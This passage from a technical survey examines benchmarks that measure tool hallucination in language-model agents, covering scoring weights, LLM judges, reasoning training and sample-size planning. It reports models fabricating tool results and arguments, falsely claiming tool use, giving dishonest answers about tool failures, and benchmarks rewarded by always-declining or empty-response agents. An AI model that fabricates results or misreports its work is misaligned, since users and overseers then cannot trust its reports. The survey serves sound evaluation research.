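R is 20 for a success and 0 for a failure. C is the number of calls beyond those the task needs, capped at 10. P is 10 if the task involves a hallucination and 0 otherwise. Xu and colleagues assume that every solvable task needs one call and every unsolvable task needs none. For a solvable task, four possible outcomes score as follows.

| Outcome | Calculation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
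| Clean success with one call | 20 − 0 − 0 | 20 |
| Success with a hallucination and two excess calls | 20 − 2 − 10 | 8 |
| Honest failure after one call | 0 − 0 − 0 | 0 |
| Hallucinated failure after one call | 0 − 0 − 10 | −10 |

On an unsolvable task, saying what is missing counts as a success and scores 20.

The score has one clear advantage over plain accuracy because it ranks an honest failure above a hallucinated one. Its weights are hard to defend, however. Xu and colleagues say that a model should prefer failing to producing a hallucinated result, yet a hallucinated success scores 8 and an honest failure scores 0.

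The weights also reward fairly reckless guessing. Suppose a model is stuck on a solvable task and can either stop, for 0 points, or invent an argument that has probability p of leading to a pass. Ignoring excess calls, a guess that passes scores 20 − 10 = 10 and one that fails scores −10, so the expected score is

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever p is above 50%. That may be acceptable for a search keyword, but not for the account number in a bank transfer. The incentive to guess could be even stronger, because RePR ignores hallucinations in failed tasks and the paper doesn't make clear whether the utility score does too. If it does, a failed guess isn't penalized, so guessing always raises the expected score.

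The penalty for excess calls is wrong for many tasks. Under the instructions for writing ToolBench's requests, published in *ToolLLM* (2023), each request should need two to five functions. A model that correctly makes four necessary calls would lose three points. A model that makes no calls on a solvable task would gain a point, because the formula as written gives C = −1.

A more transparent approach is to start with the confidence a model should have before it answers. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −k for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right gains from answering only if

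p − k(1 − p) > 0, which means p > k / (k + 1)

With k = 4, the threshold is 80%. RelyToolBench's weights for a guess correspond to k = 1. A designer can choose k by asking how sure a person would have to be before acting, and set k higher for payments than for searches.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* recommends telling the model the threshold, because otherwise no single model can be best for every penalty. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* withholds the scoring rule from the systems it tests to measure how they abstain by default. Both choices are reasonable, but they measure different things. In either case, publishing the number of runs with each outcome lets readers apply their own weights.

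### Models that always decline

On a test made up entirely of unsolvable tasks, a useless model that declines every request gets a perfect score, because it makes no hallucinated calls and gives no false answers. The tool-failure study by Sethi and colleagues, where every call fails, has the same problem.

Control tasks include requests that a model should fulfil, which exposes models that refuse indiscriminately. FAIL-TaLMs has 575 intact tasks alongside 599 with missing details and 575 with a missing tool. ToolFailBench's controls instead catch models that call a tool for everything.

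Adding controls isn't enough if the final score mixes them with everything else. If a share u of the tasks is unsolvable, a model that always declines scores u. In RelyToolBench, 610 of the 958 tasks are unsolvable, and under ToolLLM's rules, giving up on an unsolvable task is a pass. With the averaging that Xu and colleagues use, a model that declined everything without calling a tool would get:

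- a tool hallucination rate of 0%, better than every model tested
- a RePR of about 64%, above GPT-3.5-Turbo and untrained ToolLLaMA
- a utility of about 13, above GPT-4o mini and close to GPT-4o's 13.4.

We can't tell from the combined figures whether GPT-4o behaved like such a model. Xu and colleagues also chart the three sets separately, and those results are much more informative.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran an agent that returned only empty responses on the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. It passed 38% of them, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. Some of the tasks ask for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and τ-bench counts an empty response to these as a success.

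ToolBench's pass rate was vulnerable too. As *EcoAct* (2024) explains, it counted every request that a judge called unsolvable as a pass:

pass rate = (unsolvable + solved) / (unsolvable + solved + unsolved)

If a judge calls 40 of 100 requests unsolvable and those count as passes, a model that solves 30 of the other 60 has a pass rate of 70%, although it solved only half of the requests judged solvable. Under ToolLLM's written rules, a model that falsely claims to have completed an unsolvable task should fail. But according to *StableToolBench*, the scoring passed unsolvable tasks whatever the model answered.

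A paired design like AgentAbstain's solves the problem more thoroughly. As Liu and colleagues point out, an agent that always refuses scores 100% on the impossible tasks but 0% on their solvable partners, so it earns no credit for any pair. RelyToolBench could use the same design with little extra work, because its 348 unmatched-tool tasks are altered versions of its 348 original tasks.

Designers can also test a benchmark with a do-nothing agent before publishing it. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that users delegate to agents, reports that an agent giving one fixed, uninformative reply passed none of 397 tasks. This check takes little effort and would have revealed the problem in τ-bench.

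### Exact rules, text similarity and judges

Each response also needs a label before anyone can count it. Suppose a tool reports that a flight is on time, and the reference answer is "The flight is on time". An exact rule can require the same text or look for the phrase "on time". A text-similarity measure such as Rouge-L finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. If L is the length of that series, and a and b are the lengths of the two texts, then

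Rouge-L = 2L / (a + b)

in its simplest form.

| Response | Same text | Contains "on time" | Rouge-L | What a judge should conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flight is on time | Yes | Yes | 1.00 | Correct |
| The flight is not on time | No | Yes | 0.91 | Wrong |
| No delay is expected | No | No | 0.22 | Correct |

Text similarity is a poor way to detect hallucinations because it can give a false answer a high score and a correct paraphrase a low one. It is more useful for preparing data. Wang and colleagues, for example, generated two function calls for each request, one with a worked example and one without, and used Rouge-L as one check that the calls agreed.

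Exact rules work best on things with a fixed form, such as tool names, parameter names and database records. They are cheap to run and give the same result every time, but they can be too strict. *Harness as a Language* (2026) describes a run of AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks, in which agents failed 14.9% of all tasks only because they submitted a written report where the rules required no answer. With a clearer task description, only 1 of 1,251 agents made that mistake.

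A failed match doesn't prove a hallucination. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a valid answer may be missing from the list of accepted ones. Rules can also be too lenient. Zhu and colleagues advise designers who score answers by searching for a phrase to check for negations, models that list every possible answer, and answers that are easy to guess.

HammerBench requires the model to write a call at every turn, even before the user has supplied all the details, and uses exact rules to compare the call with the correct one. Llama 3.1 8B's rate of wrong parameter names was 36.8% in the first turn and 15.2% in the last, while GPT-4o's was 8.5% and 6.6%. Wang and colleagues call this the parameter hallucination rate, but they count invented values separately, with other wrong values. The comparison can show that "Boston" should have been "Chicago", but not whether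 the model misread the user or made the city up.

To settle that, someone has to read the conversation, so RelyToolBench sensibly uses GPT-4o as a judge alongside its exact rules.

### What a judge must see

A judge can't check an answer against a payload it hasn't seen. The scoring prompt in *CodeTool* (2025) gives the judge only the user's request and the model's answer, and asks whether the answer is sufficient. This may be adequate for measuring whether an answer addresses the request, but it can't detect fabrication. In the corrupted-balance example, the judge would probably mark "Your balance is $4,182.30" as solved because it looks like a complete answer.

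The judge in FAIL-TaLMs also receives a record of which tools the model called and what they returned. Treviño and colleagues ask it up to five times and take the majority verdict, which reduces random variation but doesn't correct a mistake the judge makes every time. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) gives the judge the full sequence of calls and responses, and lets it answer "Unsure" if it can't verify a claim.

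What the judge needs depends on the kind of hallucination.

| What the judge checks | What it must see |
|---|---|
| Whether a tool exists and suits the task | The request and all the tool declarations |
| Whether an argument has a basis | The whole conversation, earlier payloads and any declared defaults |
| Whether an answer has a basis | The payloads and the request |
| Whether a reason for declining is true | The tool declarations and the payloads |
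| Whether a report of work is true | The complete call log |

The prompt for RelyToolBench's judge of invented values includes the "interaction history with the user", the tool's parameters and the call, but doesn't mention earlier payloads. If the history leaves them out, the judge could label a value as invented when the model got it from a tool. In the lamp example, this could happen to order number 7731, which came from the first payload and never appeared in the customer's message.

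### How well judges agree with people

Researchers validate a judge by comparing its labels with those of human annotators. For RelyToolBench, Xu and colleagues took 150 calls that their evaluator had labelled, 50 as free of hallucination, 50 as containing invented values and 50 as using irrelevant tools. Annotators agreed with 46, 45 and 48 of these labels respectively, for an overall accuracy of 92.7% (139 of 150).

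That accuracy is good enough to compare models with very different rates, but less so for measuring the best ones. Let h be the share of calls that the evaluator labels as hallucinations, a the share of those labels that are wrong, and b the share of its "no hallucination" labels that are wrong. The true rate is then

h(1 − a) + (1 − h)b

In the sample, a was 7 in 100 and b was 4 in 50. Applying these values to Llama 3.1 8B's reported 50.8% gives about 51%, so the errors nearly cancel. Applying them to GPT-4o's 8.3% gives about 15%, nearly double the reported figure. These estimates are rough because the sample came from other models and a rate based on four errors in 50 is very uncertain. But they show that when hallucinations are rare, the judge can miss more than it finds.

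The validation also covers only the labels on calls. RePR further depends on judging whether the task passed and whether the answer relied on a hallucinated call, and Xu and colleagues report no human check of either judgement.

Sethi and colleagues report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. The correction matters when one label is very common. If 95% of responses are honest, a judge that calls everything honest agrees with people 95% of the time, but its kappa is 0.

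On a 30-item sample, their judge reached a kappa of 0.89, with 94.4% agreement. RelyToolBench's evaluator has the same kappa, with 92.7% agreement. It used three labels equally often in its sample, so the agreement expected by chance is one third, and κ = (0.927 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 0.89.

The tool-failure figure rests on much less evidence, because it covers only requests within the tool's declared purpose. The sample had 30 items, so 94.4% agreement must mean 17 of 18, which is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 74% to 99%. The other 12 items include the ten "unfaithful refusal" labels that the annotator rejected, so agreement on the full sample was at most 19 of 30, or 63%. These results don't justify assuming that the judge is reliable on requests outside the tool's purpose.

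The judge also found all ten fabrications in the sample, which is encouraging, but a judge that missed a quarter of all fabrications would still find all ten about 6% of the time. If a label is right about 93% of the time, researchers need roughly 100 examples to estimate its accuracy to within five percentage points.

A judge's accuracy on one set of answers may not carry over to another. *ToolLLM* reports that its ChatGPT judge agreed with people on 87.1% of pass-or-fail decisions. *AnyTool* (2024) found only 73.9% agreement for GPT-3.5 on a different agent's answers, compared with 96.5% for GPT-4. *StableToolBench* also concluded that GPT-3.5 was unsuitable as a judge. Researchers who change the judge, the prompt or the type of task therefore need to validate the judge again.

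People can miss the same errors as a judge if they see the same incomplete evidence. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) trained an evaluator on labels from a GPT-4 model that was given only the request and the final answer. The evaluator matched two annotators on 88.3% of 77 samples. High agreement on whether an answer looks complete doesn't show that the evaluator can distinguish true answers from false ones.

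### Judges from the same family

A judge may favour answers written in its own style, and it may make the same mistakes as the tested model. For example, a judge that tends to assume New York when a user gives no city may accept the same assumption when it grades another model.

This risk applies to both validated studies. GPT-4o judged its own results in RelyToolBench, where it had the lowest hallucination rate. It also labelled the examples that Xu and colleagues used for part of Relign's training, so some of the improvement could come from learning what GPT-4o accepts. Results on Gorilla's tasks provide some independent evidence that the improvement is real. With the correct documentation supplied, training reduced Llama 3.1 8B's hallucination rate from 7.8–10.4% to 3.2–7.7%, depending on the library.

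In the tool-failure study, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sethi and colleagues tried a second judge but abandoned it because it never used the "unfaithful refusal" label. They see this as weak evidence that the distinction needs a capable judge. It could equally mean that the distinction depends on which judge applies it, and one annotator's labels can't show which explanation is right. In a stronger test, several people would label the responses on which judges from different model families disagree, without knowing which model wrote each response or how either judge labelled it.

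## Testing a cause: reasoning training and tool hallucination

Researchers can rarely tell from the scores of finished models why one hallucinates more than another, because the models differ in too many ways. For example, ToolBeHonest links long replies to low scores in open-weight models, but this doesn't show whether the length caused the errors. To find out, researchers have to change the reasoning and measure hallucination before and after. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues do this with a benchmark small enough to run repeatedly during training.

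### SimpleToolHalluBench

The benchmark tests whether a model declines when it has no suitable tool. Yin and colleagues took 349 tools from AgentSafetyBench, a set of safety tests for agents, and had ChatGPT-4o write two requests for each. Two annotators removed any request that a model could partly answer from memory, and a third settled disagreements. This left 296 tools, each with one request per setting.

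| | No tool | Irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | A one-line prompt that declares no tools | One declared tool that can't do the job |
| What the user writes | A request that names the missing tool, such as `get_restaurant_address` | A request that describes the job without naming a tool, such as rerouting a vehicle around roadworks |
| A hallucinated response | Claims to have used the tool and gives the address "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA" | Calls a tool for calibrating sensors, with an invented vehicle ID |

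The first setting is harder than it looks, because the user's message implies that the tool exists and nothing in the prompt contradicts it. The two settings also use different requests, so the gap between their scores doesn't measure the effect of adding a distractor.

The score for each setting is the share of the 296 responses that a judge, DeepSeek-R1, labels as hallucinations. A response counts as a hallucination if it claims that the tool exists, uses it, tries to create it, or answers the request directly. A response is correct if it says that the tool is unavailable. Yin and colleagues checked some of the labels by hand but report no agreement rate.

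One published example of a hallucination contains only a sentence of reasoning, with no tool call and no message to the user. If the judge reads reasoning as well as answers, a model that reasons has more text in which to make a mistake. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of unanswerable questions, normally avoids this problem by scoring only the final response.

SimpleToolHalluBench has no control tasks to expose models that always decline, so Yin and colleagues measure each trained model's ability separately.

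### Training on tools, then on mathematics

The first two experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the rewarded responses more likely. The method, called GRPO, samples several responses to the same task and compares them. If a response earns reward r, the group's average reward is r̄ and the standard deviation of its rewards is s, the response's advantage is

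A = (r − r̄) / s

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ReCall, a published recipe in which the model reasons, calls tools, reads the results and continues. The training tasks came from SynTool, a synthetic collection in which every task can be solved with the tools provided. The model's reward on separate SynTool tasks rose from 0.22 to 0.45. Its hallucination rate rose from 34.8% to 90.2% when it had no tool, and from 54.7% to 100% when it had an irrelevant one.

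The model might have learned that every request needs a tool. To test this, the researchers trained the same starting model on GSM8K, a set of math word problems that involve no tools. Its accuracy on the problems improved, and both hallucination rates again rose as training went on. When a user asked the math-trained model to change the end date of a project timeline, it called a tool for changing a vehicle's route and entered the timeline's ID as the name of the route. Training on tool use therefore can't fully explain the increase in hallucination.

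### Distilled models and a thinking switch

Besides reinforcement learning, distillation can get a model to reason more by training it on the outputs of a stronger one. Some Qwen3 models also have a thinking mode that users can switch on or off. Yin and colleagues compared models of both kinds, along with larger models that come in standard and reasoning versions. The table gives their hallucination rates in percent.

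| Comparison | No tool, standard | No tool, reasoning | Irrelevant tool, standard | Irrelevant tool, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 34.8 | 74.3 | 54.7 | 78.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 62.5 | 96.3 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off and on | 4.1 | 5.4 | 36.2 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 5.1 | 8.8 | 46.6 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, two versions | 3.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 | 32.1 |
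| Qwen3-235B, two versions | 3.7 | 6.1 | 23.3 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 10.8 | 17.6 | 33.8 | 42.6 |
| Kimi K2, two versions | 1.0 | 4.4 | 15.5 | 21.3 |

The thinking switch gives the cleanest comparison, because the model itself stays the same. But three of its four rises are small. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, n is 296, and the two sets of responses are independent samples, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

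1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

| Model and setting | Rise with thinking on, in points |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no tool | 1.3 ± 3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, irrelevant tool | 20.6 ± 7.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, no tool | 3.7 ± 4.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, irrelevant tool | 4.1 ± 8.0 |

Only the 8B model's rise with an irrelevant tool is clearly beyond chance, and a difference in prompts may have caused it. In that setting, the paper gives separate prompts for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and only the reasoning prompt tells the model to think before it calls a function. If the two Qwen3 modes received different prompts, the experiment changed the prompt as well as the reasoning mode.

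A paired analysis might detect smaller effects, since both modes answered the same questions. With an irrelevant tool, Qwen3-32B produced 12 more hallucinations with thinking on than with it off. That difference would be statistically significant if at most 37 questions in total changed label between modes, but the paper doesn't report how many did.

All 16 comparisons in the main table go in the same direction, which would rarely happen by chance. DeepSeek's increases are larger than chance would explain in both settings, so the problem isn't limited to small models. However, V3 and R1 were trained separately, so they may differ in more than reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B shows little change in the irrelevant-tool setting because it already failed on 295 of the 296 requests and could make only one more error.

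### Removing the reasoning step

To separate the effects of reasoning and reinforcement learning, Yin and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on SynTool, using the same data, reward function and training settings. One version had to write out its reasoning before acting, as in the first experiment, and the other called tools directly.

| Training | Hallucination, no tool (%) | Hallucination, irrelevant tool (%) | SynTool reward |
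|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| Without a reasoning step | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| With a reasoning step | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |

The no-tool rate rose by 55.4 points with the reasoning step but only 6.6 points without it, which is within the margin of error of 7.8. This difference is the paper's best evidence that reasoning matters.

But the reasoning version also gained more reward than the direct version (0.23 compared with 0.06), so part of the difference in hallucination may come from having learned the task more thoroughly. Dividing by the reward gain is a crude correction, but the no-tool rate still rose faster in the reasoning version, by about 2.4 points per 0.01 of reward compared with 1.1 in the direct version.

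A fairer test would compare the two at the same reward. Yin and colleagues saved a checkpoint of the reasoning version every 100 training steps, so they could compare the hallucination rate of the checkpoint with reward closest to 0.28 against 41.4%. They should also repeat the training, because the margins above account only for the choice of questions and not for variation between training runs.

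### Competing explanations

Yin and colleagues found little sign that training had also damaged the model's general ability to follow instructions. After ReCall training, the model's score fell from 62.4 to 59.8 on IFEval, a test of simple instructions, and from 60.8 to 59.4 on ComplexBench, which combines several constraints. Its score on multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard rose from 13.6 to 23.5.

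These results rule out a general collapse, but the model could still be too obedient. In the no-tool setting, the user asks the model to use a particular tool, and an overly obedient model will respond as if it had used that tool. Such a model could still score well on IFEval.

Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, attributes tool hallucination after reasoning training to the reward. In GSM8K training, a correct number earns a reward and anything else earns nothing, so a response that declines has r = 0. Because the group's average reward can't be below 0, that response's advantage is never positive. Training can make declining rarer but never directly rewards it. Ravikumar argues that the model learns to always produce an answer and carries this habit over to requests it should decline.

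This argument fits the mathematics result well, but it doesn't fully explain the ablation. Both versions trained on the same reward, but only the one that reasoned became much worse. The reward could still be the main cause if the direct version had learned too little for the habit to show.

It is also unclear whether the reasoning itself causes the model's errors. In *StateAlign*, Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B requests that lacked a required value. The model identified the gap in its reasoning in 95% of responses but asked the user for the value in only 65%. In one case, it decided in its reasoning to ask for the user's phone number, then called the tool with "+1234567890".

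Yin and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the model. They compared its activations before and after mathematics training, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. The score stayed above 0.9 for mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers for tool requests. They interpret this as damage to the parts of the model that handle tools.

But the tool requests were also unlike anything in the training data, so the model's activations may have shifted for unfamiliar inputs in general. In a check in the paper's appendix, activations for tool tasks and mathematics problems shifted by similar amounts after training on SynTool, which makes a tool-specific effect less likely.

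### "Causal" or "associated"

The abstract on the conference page for *The Reasoning Trap* claims "a causal relationship" between reasoning and hallucination, but the full paper mostly uses weaker wording, such as "systematically associated".

The experiments support the claim that the training caused the increase in tool hallucination. Yin and colleagues changed one model by a known procedure, and the rise in the first experiment was far too large to be chance. The experiments don't establish that better reasoning was the part of the procedure responsible, and all the team's own training runs started from a single 7-billion-parameter model. The tasks are also single-step, so the results don't show how often the same model would hallucinate in a long run where it could look for another tool.

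Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, set a stricter standard for this kind of claim. Let ΔR be the change in reasoning ability and ΔF the change in factual reliability after one specified intervention, with everything else held fixed. The intervention has the harmful effect if

ΔR > δ_R and ΔF < −δ_F

where δ_R and δ_F are the smallest changes that matter, chosen in advance. The statistical uncertainty must also be small enough to confirm both changes. None of the 58 sources they reviewed met this standard. They cite *The Reasoning Trap* for showing a particular way in which models fail, and they stress that failing to meet the standard leaves the question open. It doesn't show that reasoning is harmless.

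### Does more honesty mean less ability?

Yin and colleagues tried two ways to repair the ReCall model. Telling it not to use tools it hadn't been given barely helped, lowering the no-tool rate from 90.2% to 87.5%. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the better one. The better response was to admit that the tool was missing or, when it was available, to use it, so that the model wouldn't learn to decline everything.

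DPO cut the no-tool rate to 55.8% and the irrelevant-tool rate from 100% to 71.4%, but the SynTool reward fell from 0.45 to 0.34. The paper concludes that reducing hallucination "unavoidably degrades utility". One training run can't show that the loss is unavoidable, because a different mix of pairs or a shorter run might have given a better balance.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a technical report on an open reasoning model, describes 50 steps of direct preference optimization (DPO) that reduced calls to undeclared tools and raised reasoning accuracy. The released model doesn't use DPO because reinforcement learning had already worked about as well.

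Lu and colleagues provide a closer test because they used SimpleToolHalluBench. They trained models on about 30,000 situations, including some where the right response is to ask the user, look something up or decline. One version of the training rewarded only the outcome.

The full StateAlign method adds a comparison between paired situations, such as one in which the user has given an image's ID and one in which the ID is missing. A fixed copy of the starting model scores each token, or piece of text, that the model in training writes:

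score = log P(token | actual situation) − log P(token | paired situation)

The method limits scores to between −1 and 1. A positive score means the token fits the actual situation better, and training makes that token more likely. A response that mentions the missing ID and then assumes one anyway can therefore receive positive scores for the first part and negative scores for the second.

| Model | Training | Berkeley multi-turn accuracy (%) | Hallucination, no tool (%) | Hallucination, irrelevant tool (%) |
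|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 39.8 | 49.9 | 28.4 |
| | Outcome only | 46.9 | 54.7 | 31.8 |
| | StateAlign | 48.3 | 44.1 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 45.5 | 59.8 | 28.2 |
| | Outcome only | 53.0 | 62.2 | 30.3 |
| | StateAlign | 55.2 | 56.1 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 47.6 | 53.9 | 20.7 |
| | Outcome only | 54.3 | 56.9 | 25.2 |
| | StateAlign | 54.8 | 45.0 | 22.6 |

Results from outcome-only training partly support *The Reasoning Trap*. The training raised both hallucination rates at every model size, but only by 2 to 5 points, while accuracy rose by about 7 points. The hallucination rates rose even though the training rewarded the model for declining impossible tasks, so Ravikumar's explanation may be incomplete too. A simpler reward on the same data slightly lowered both rates for Qwen3-8B, which suggests that the details of the reward matter.

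The full method raised accuracy and lowered the no-tool rate in all five models tested. Llama 3.1 8B changed the most. Its no-tool rate fell from 72.6% to 15.7%, its irrelevant-tool rate fell from 98.8% to 42.6%, and its accuracy rose from 8.0% to 26.1%. The trade-off is therefore avoidable, at least in models of this size.

The same results raise doubts about comparing scores across papers. Yin and colleagues reported rates of 5.4% and 56.8% for Qwen3-8B with thinking on, whereas Lu and colleagues measured 59.8% and 28.2% before any training. The papers used different judges, and Lu and colleagues limited each response to 2,048 tokens, including reasoning. The two papers' figures for Llama 3.1 8B are much closer, so the way each team ran Qwen3 probably explains more of the gap than the judge does. SimpleToolHalluBench can compare versions of a model under one setup, but its absolute rates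 don't apply to other setups.

### Unanswerable questions without tools

Related work suggests that the problem extends beyond tools. *AbstentionBench* found that models fine-tuned for reasoning were worse at declining unanswerable questions than the versions they came from. Ravikumar gives the average drop as 24%, based on only two pairs of models. In *AbstentionBench*, letting one model reason for longer improved its accuracy, but its ability to abstain stayed the same on one set of questions and got worse on another.

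*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also traces the weakness to reasoning training and reduces it by rewarding models for reasoning efficiently.

Restoring abstention may need very little data. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, trained Qwen3 models to imitate copies of themselves that had been told to abstain when necessary. Ten updates on a single unanswerable arithmetic problem improved abstention across seven benchmarks. If so little training is enough, reasoning training probably leaves the ability to recognise a missing premise largely intact and mainly changes how the model responds to one.

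### Newer and larger models

Most of the evidence on leading 2026 models comes from turning reasoning up or down rather than from training the same model with and without reasoning, and the results are mixed.

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 mini to fix bugs that didn't exist. The model left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at the lowest reasoning effort and 65.8% at the highest, a difference smaller than the margin of error. Changing the prompt had a larger effect.

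*HalluWorld* (2026) found that extended thinking lowered Claude Opus 4.6's error rate from 3.7% to 1.7% on questions about what the model could observe, but raised it from 20.1% to 25.2% on questions about what would happen next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. *HalluWorld* suggests that predicting events gives a model more opportunity to invent plausible intermediate steps.

Some studies found that agents hallucinated more without reasoning. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) compared two versions of a model that operates a computer and found that the non-reasoning version invented tool names and more often stopped before finishing the task. In *Natural-Language Zero-Knowledge Verification via Skeptical MCP Tools* (2026), the only fabricated outcomes were seven replies written without a tool call, all by models running without reasoning. Both studies gave the models useful tools,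 whereas SimpleToolHalluBench never does.

That difference may explain much of the disagreement. If reasoning makes a model more likely to use tools, it should help when a suitable tool exists and do harm when none does. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) offers some support. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 often answered questions about data without looking at the data, and turning reasoning on stopped this. Reasoning affected GPT-5.5 much less. Even at high effort, it answered 78% of the tasks in one benchmark without using a tool, compared with 89% at its default setting.

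Akash and Gupta found that Anthropic's models almost never invented tool names, but those models could see a list of real tools, so the result doesn't settle whether reasoning training causes tool hallucination. Researchers could test this directly by training several copies of one strong model, with and without a reasoning step, and with and without impossible tasks where declining is rewarded. They could then compare the copies at equal ability on paired requests, one with the right tool and one without it. If reasoning only makes a model more likely to act, the copies that reason should do better on the first request in each pair and worse on the second.

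## Dividing a test budget between depth and breadth

Suppose a team has the budget to collect and label 600 responses from a tool-augmented model. It can use them for depth, to find where in a task the model fails, or for breadth, to find the conditions under which it fails. It can also run the same tasks several times to see whether the results hold. Each choice leaves fewer responses for the others, and the team can work out much of this tradeoff before running anything.

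### What 600 responses can measure

The simplest plan is to use 600 different tasks in one condition, such as a tool that times out. If a model hallucinates on a share p of n independent tasks, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

At a hallucination rate of 10%, testing 600 tasks under one condition gives a margin of error of ±2.4 percentage points. If a team instead tests six conditions with 100 tasks each, the margin is ±5.9 points for each condition and ±8.3 points for the difference between two conditions. The team could then tell a 10% rate from a 30% rate, but probably not from a 15% rate.

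Splitting the tasks across conditions does not widen the margin on the overall average, which is still ±2.4 points. The margin shrinks if the rates differ between conditions. For example, if the rate is 50% in one condition, 10% in another and zero in the other four, the average is still 10%, but its margin is ±1.9 points.

For depth, the team could ask three successive questions about each of 200 tasks, as ToolBeHonest does. The answers are then paired, which helps when comparing one question with another. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for two models that answer the same n questions, and it also works for one model that answers two questions, A and B, about each of n tasks:

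variance of the difference = [Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)] / n

A task that is hard at one level tends to be hard at the next, so the covariance is usually positive and the estimated difference is more precise than it would be with separate tasks.

The drawback is that 600 answers about 200 tasks carry less information about the overall rate than 600 answers about 600 tasks. If each task supplies m answers with a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of the overall rate grows by a factor of

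1 + (m − 1)ρ

With three answers and a correlation of 0.5, the variance doubles, so the 600 answers are as informative as 300 independent ones. If an error on the first question always carries over to the others, they are only as informative as 200.

The table compares five ways to use 600 responses, assuming a 10% rate throughout and a correlation of 0.5 between responses to the same task.

| Design | Different tasks | Margin on the overall rate | Margin on a difference between two conditions or questions |
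|---|---|---|---|
| One condition | 600 | ±2.4 | None to compare |
| Six conditions, different tasks in each | 600 | ±2.4 | ±8.3 |
| Six conditions, same tasks in each | 100 | ±4.5 | ±5.9 |
| Three questions about each task | 200 | ±3.4 | ±4.2 |
| Five runs of each task | 120 | ±4.2 | None to compare |

A team should reuse its tasks across conditions if it wants to know which condition does the most harm, but not if it wants one precise overall rate.

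### Items that share a template

Tasks with different wording can still be closely related. In the tool-failure test by Sethi and colleagues, all the items about one fictional system share a tool declaration and a request template. If a model misreads one item about a system, it may misread the others for the same reason.

The researchers allowed for this by resampling whole systems. They drew 16 systems at random from the 16 tested, allowing repeats, and kept all the items of each system they drew. They then recalculated the rate, repeated the process 4,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results. The dishonest rate was 14.10%, with an interval from 8.05% to 20.75%. Treating the 688 items as independent would have given a margin of only ±2.6 points, so the items provided about as much precision as 115 independent ones.

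Miller found an even larger effect in DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. The correct standard error was 3.05 times the one that ignored this grouping. Another 50 items from an existing template take little work to write, but they may add much less information than a few items about a new system.

### When no errors occur

The usual margin of error formula fails when a model makes no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be without making a clean result very unlikely. If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent calls without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

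(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

This is the rule behind the 0.115% limit for Anthropic's models, which invented no tool names in 2,599 calls.

When errors are rare, each added condition requires many more tasks. If a model makes no errors on 600 tasks, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is 0.5% when all the tasks test one condition, but 3% per condition when they are split evenly across six. To show that a rate is below 1 in 1,000, a team needs about 3,000 tasks without an error in every condition it cares about.

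Shared templates matter here too. Under the deployment prompt, Sethi and colleagues found no dishonest answers in 172 items with a signalled failure. If the items are independent, the upper limit on the rate of dishonest answers is 1.7%. If all the items about one system always succeed or fail together, there are effectively only 16 observations, and the limit is 17%. The right limit is somewhere between the two.

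### What an average hides

Models with different weaknesses can get the same total on ToolBeHonest, as in these invented scores for its three levels.

| Model | Solvability | Plan | Missing tool | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| B | 55 | 50 | 45 | 50 |

Model A's main weakness is planning, while model B misses almost half of the impossible tasks. Adding more tasks would not separate the two averages, but 50 tasks would be enough to detect the 35-point gap in solvability, with a margin of about ±16 points. Establishing a profile of scores can therefore take fewer tasks than establishing a precise average.

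An average over conditions has a further problem, because it depends on how many items the designer gave each condition. If condition c makes up a share w_c of real use and the model's error rate in it is r_c, the rate in use is

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_kr_k

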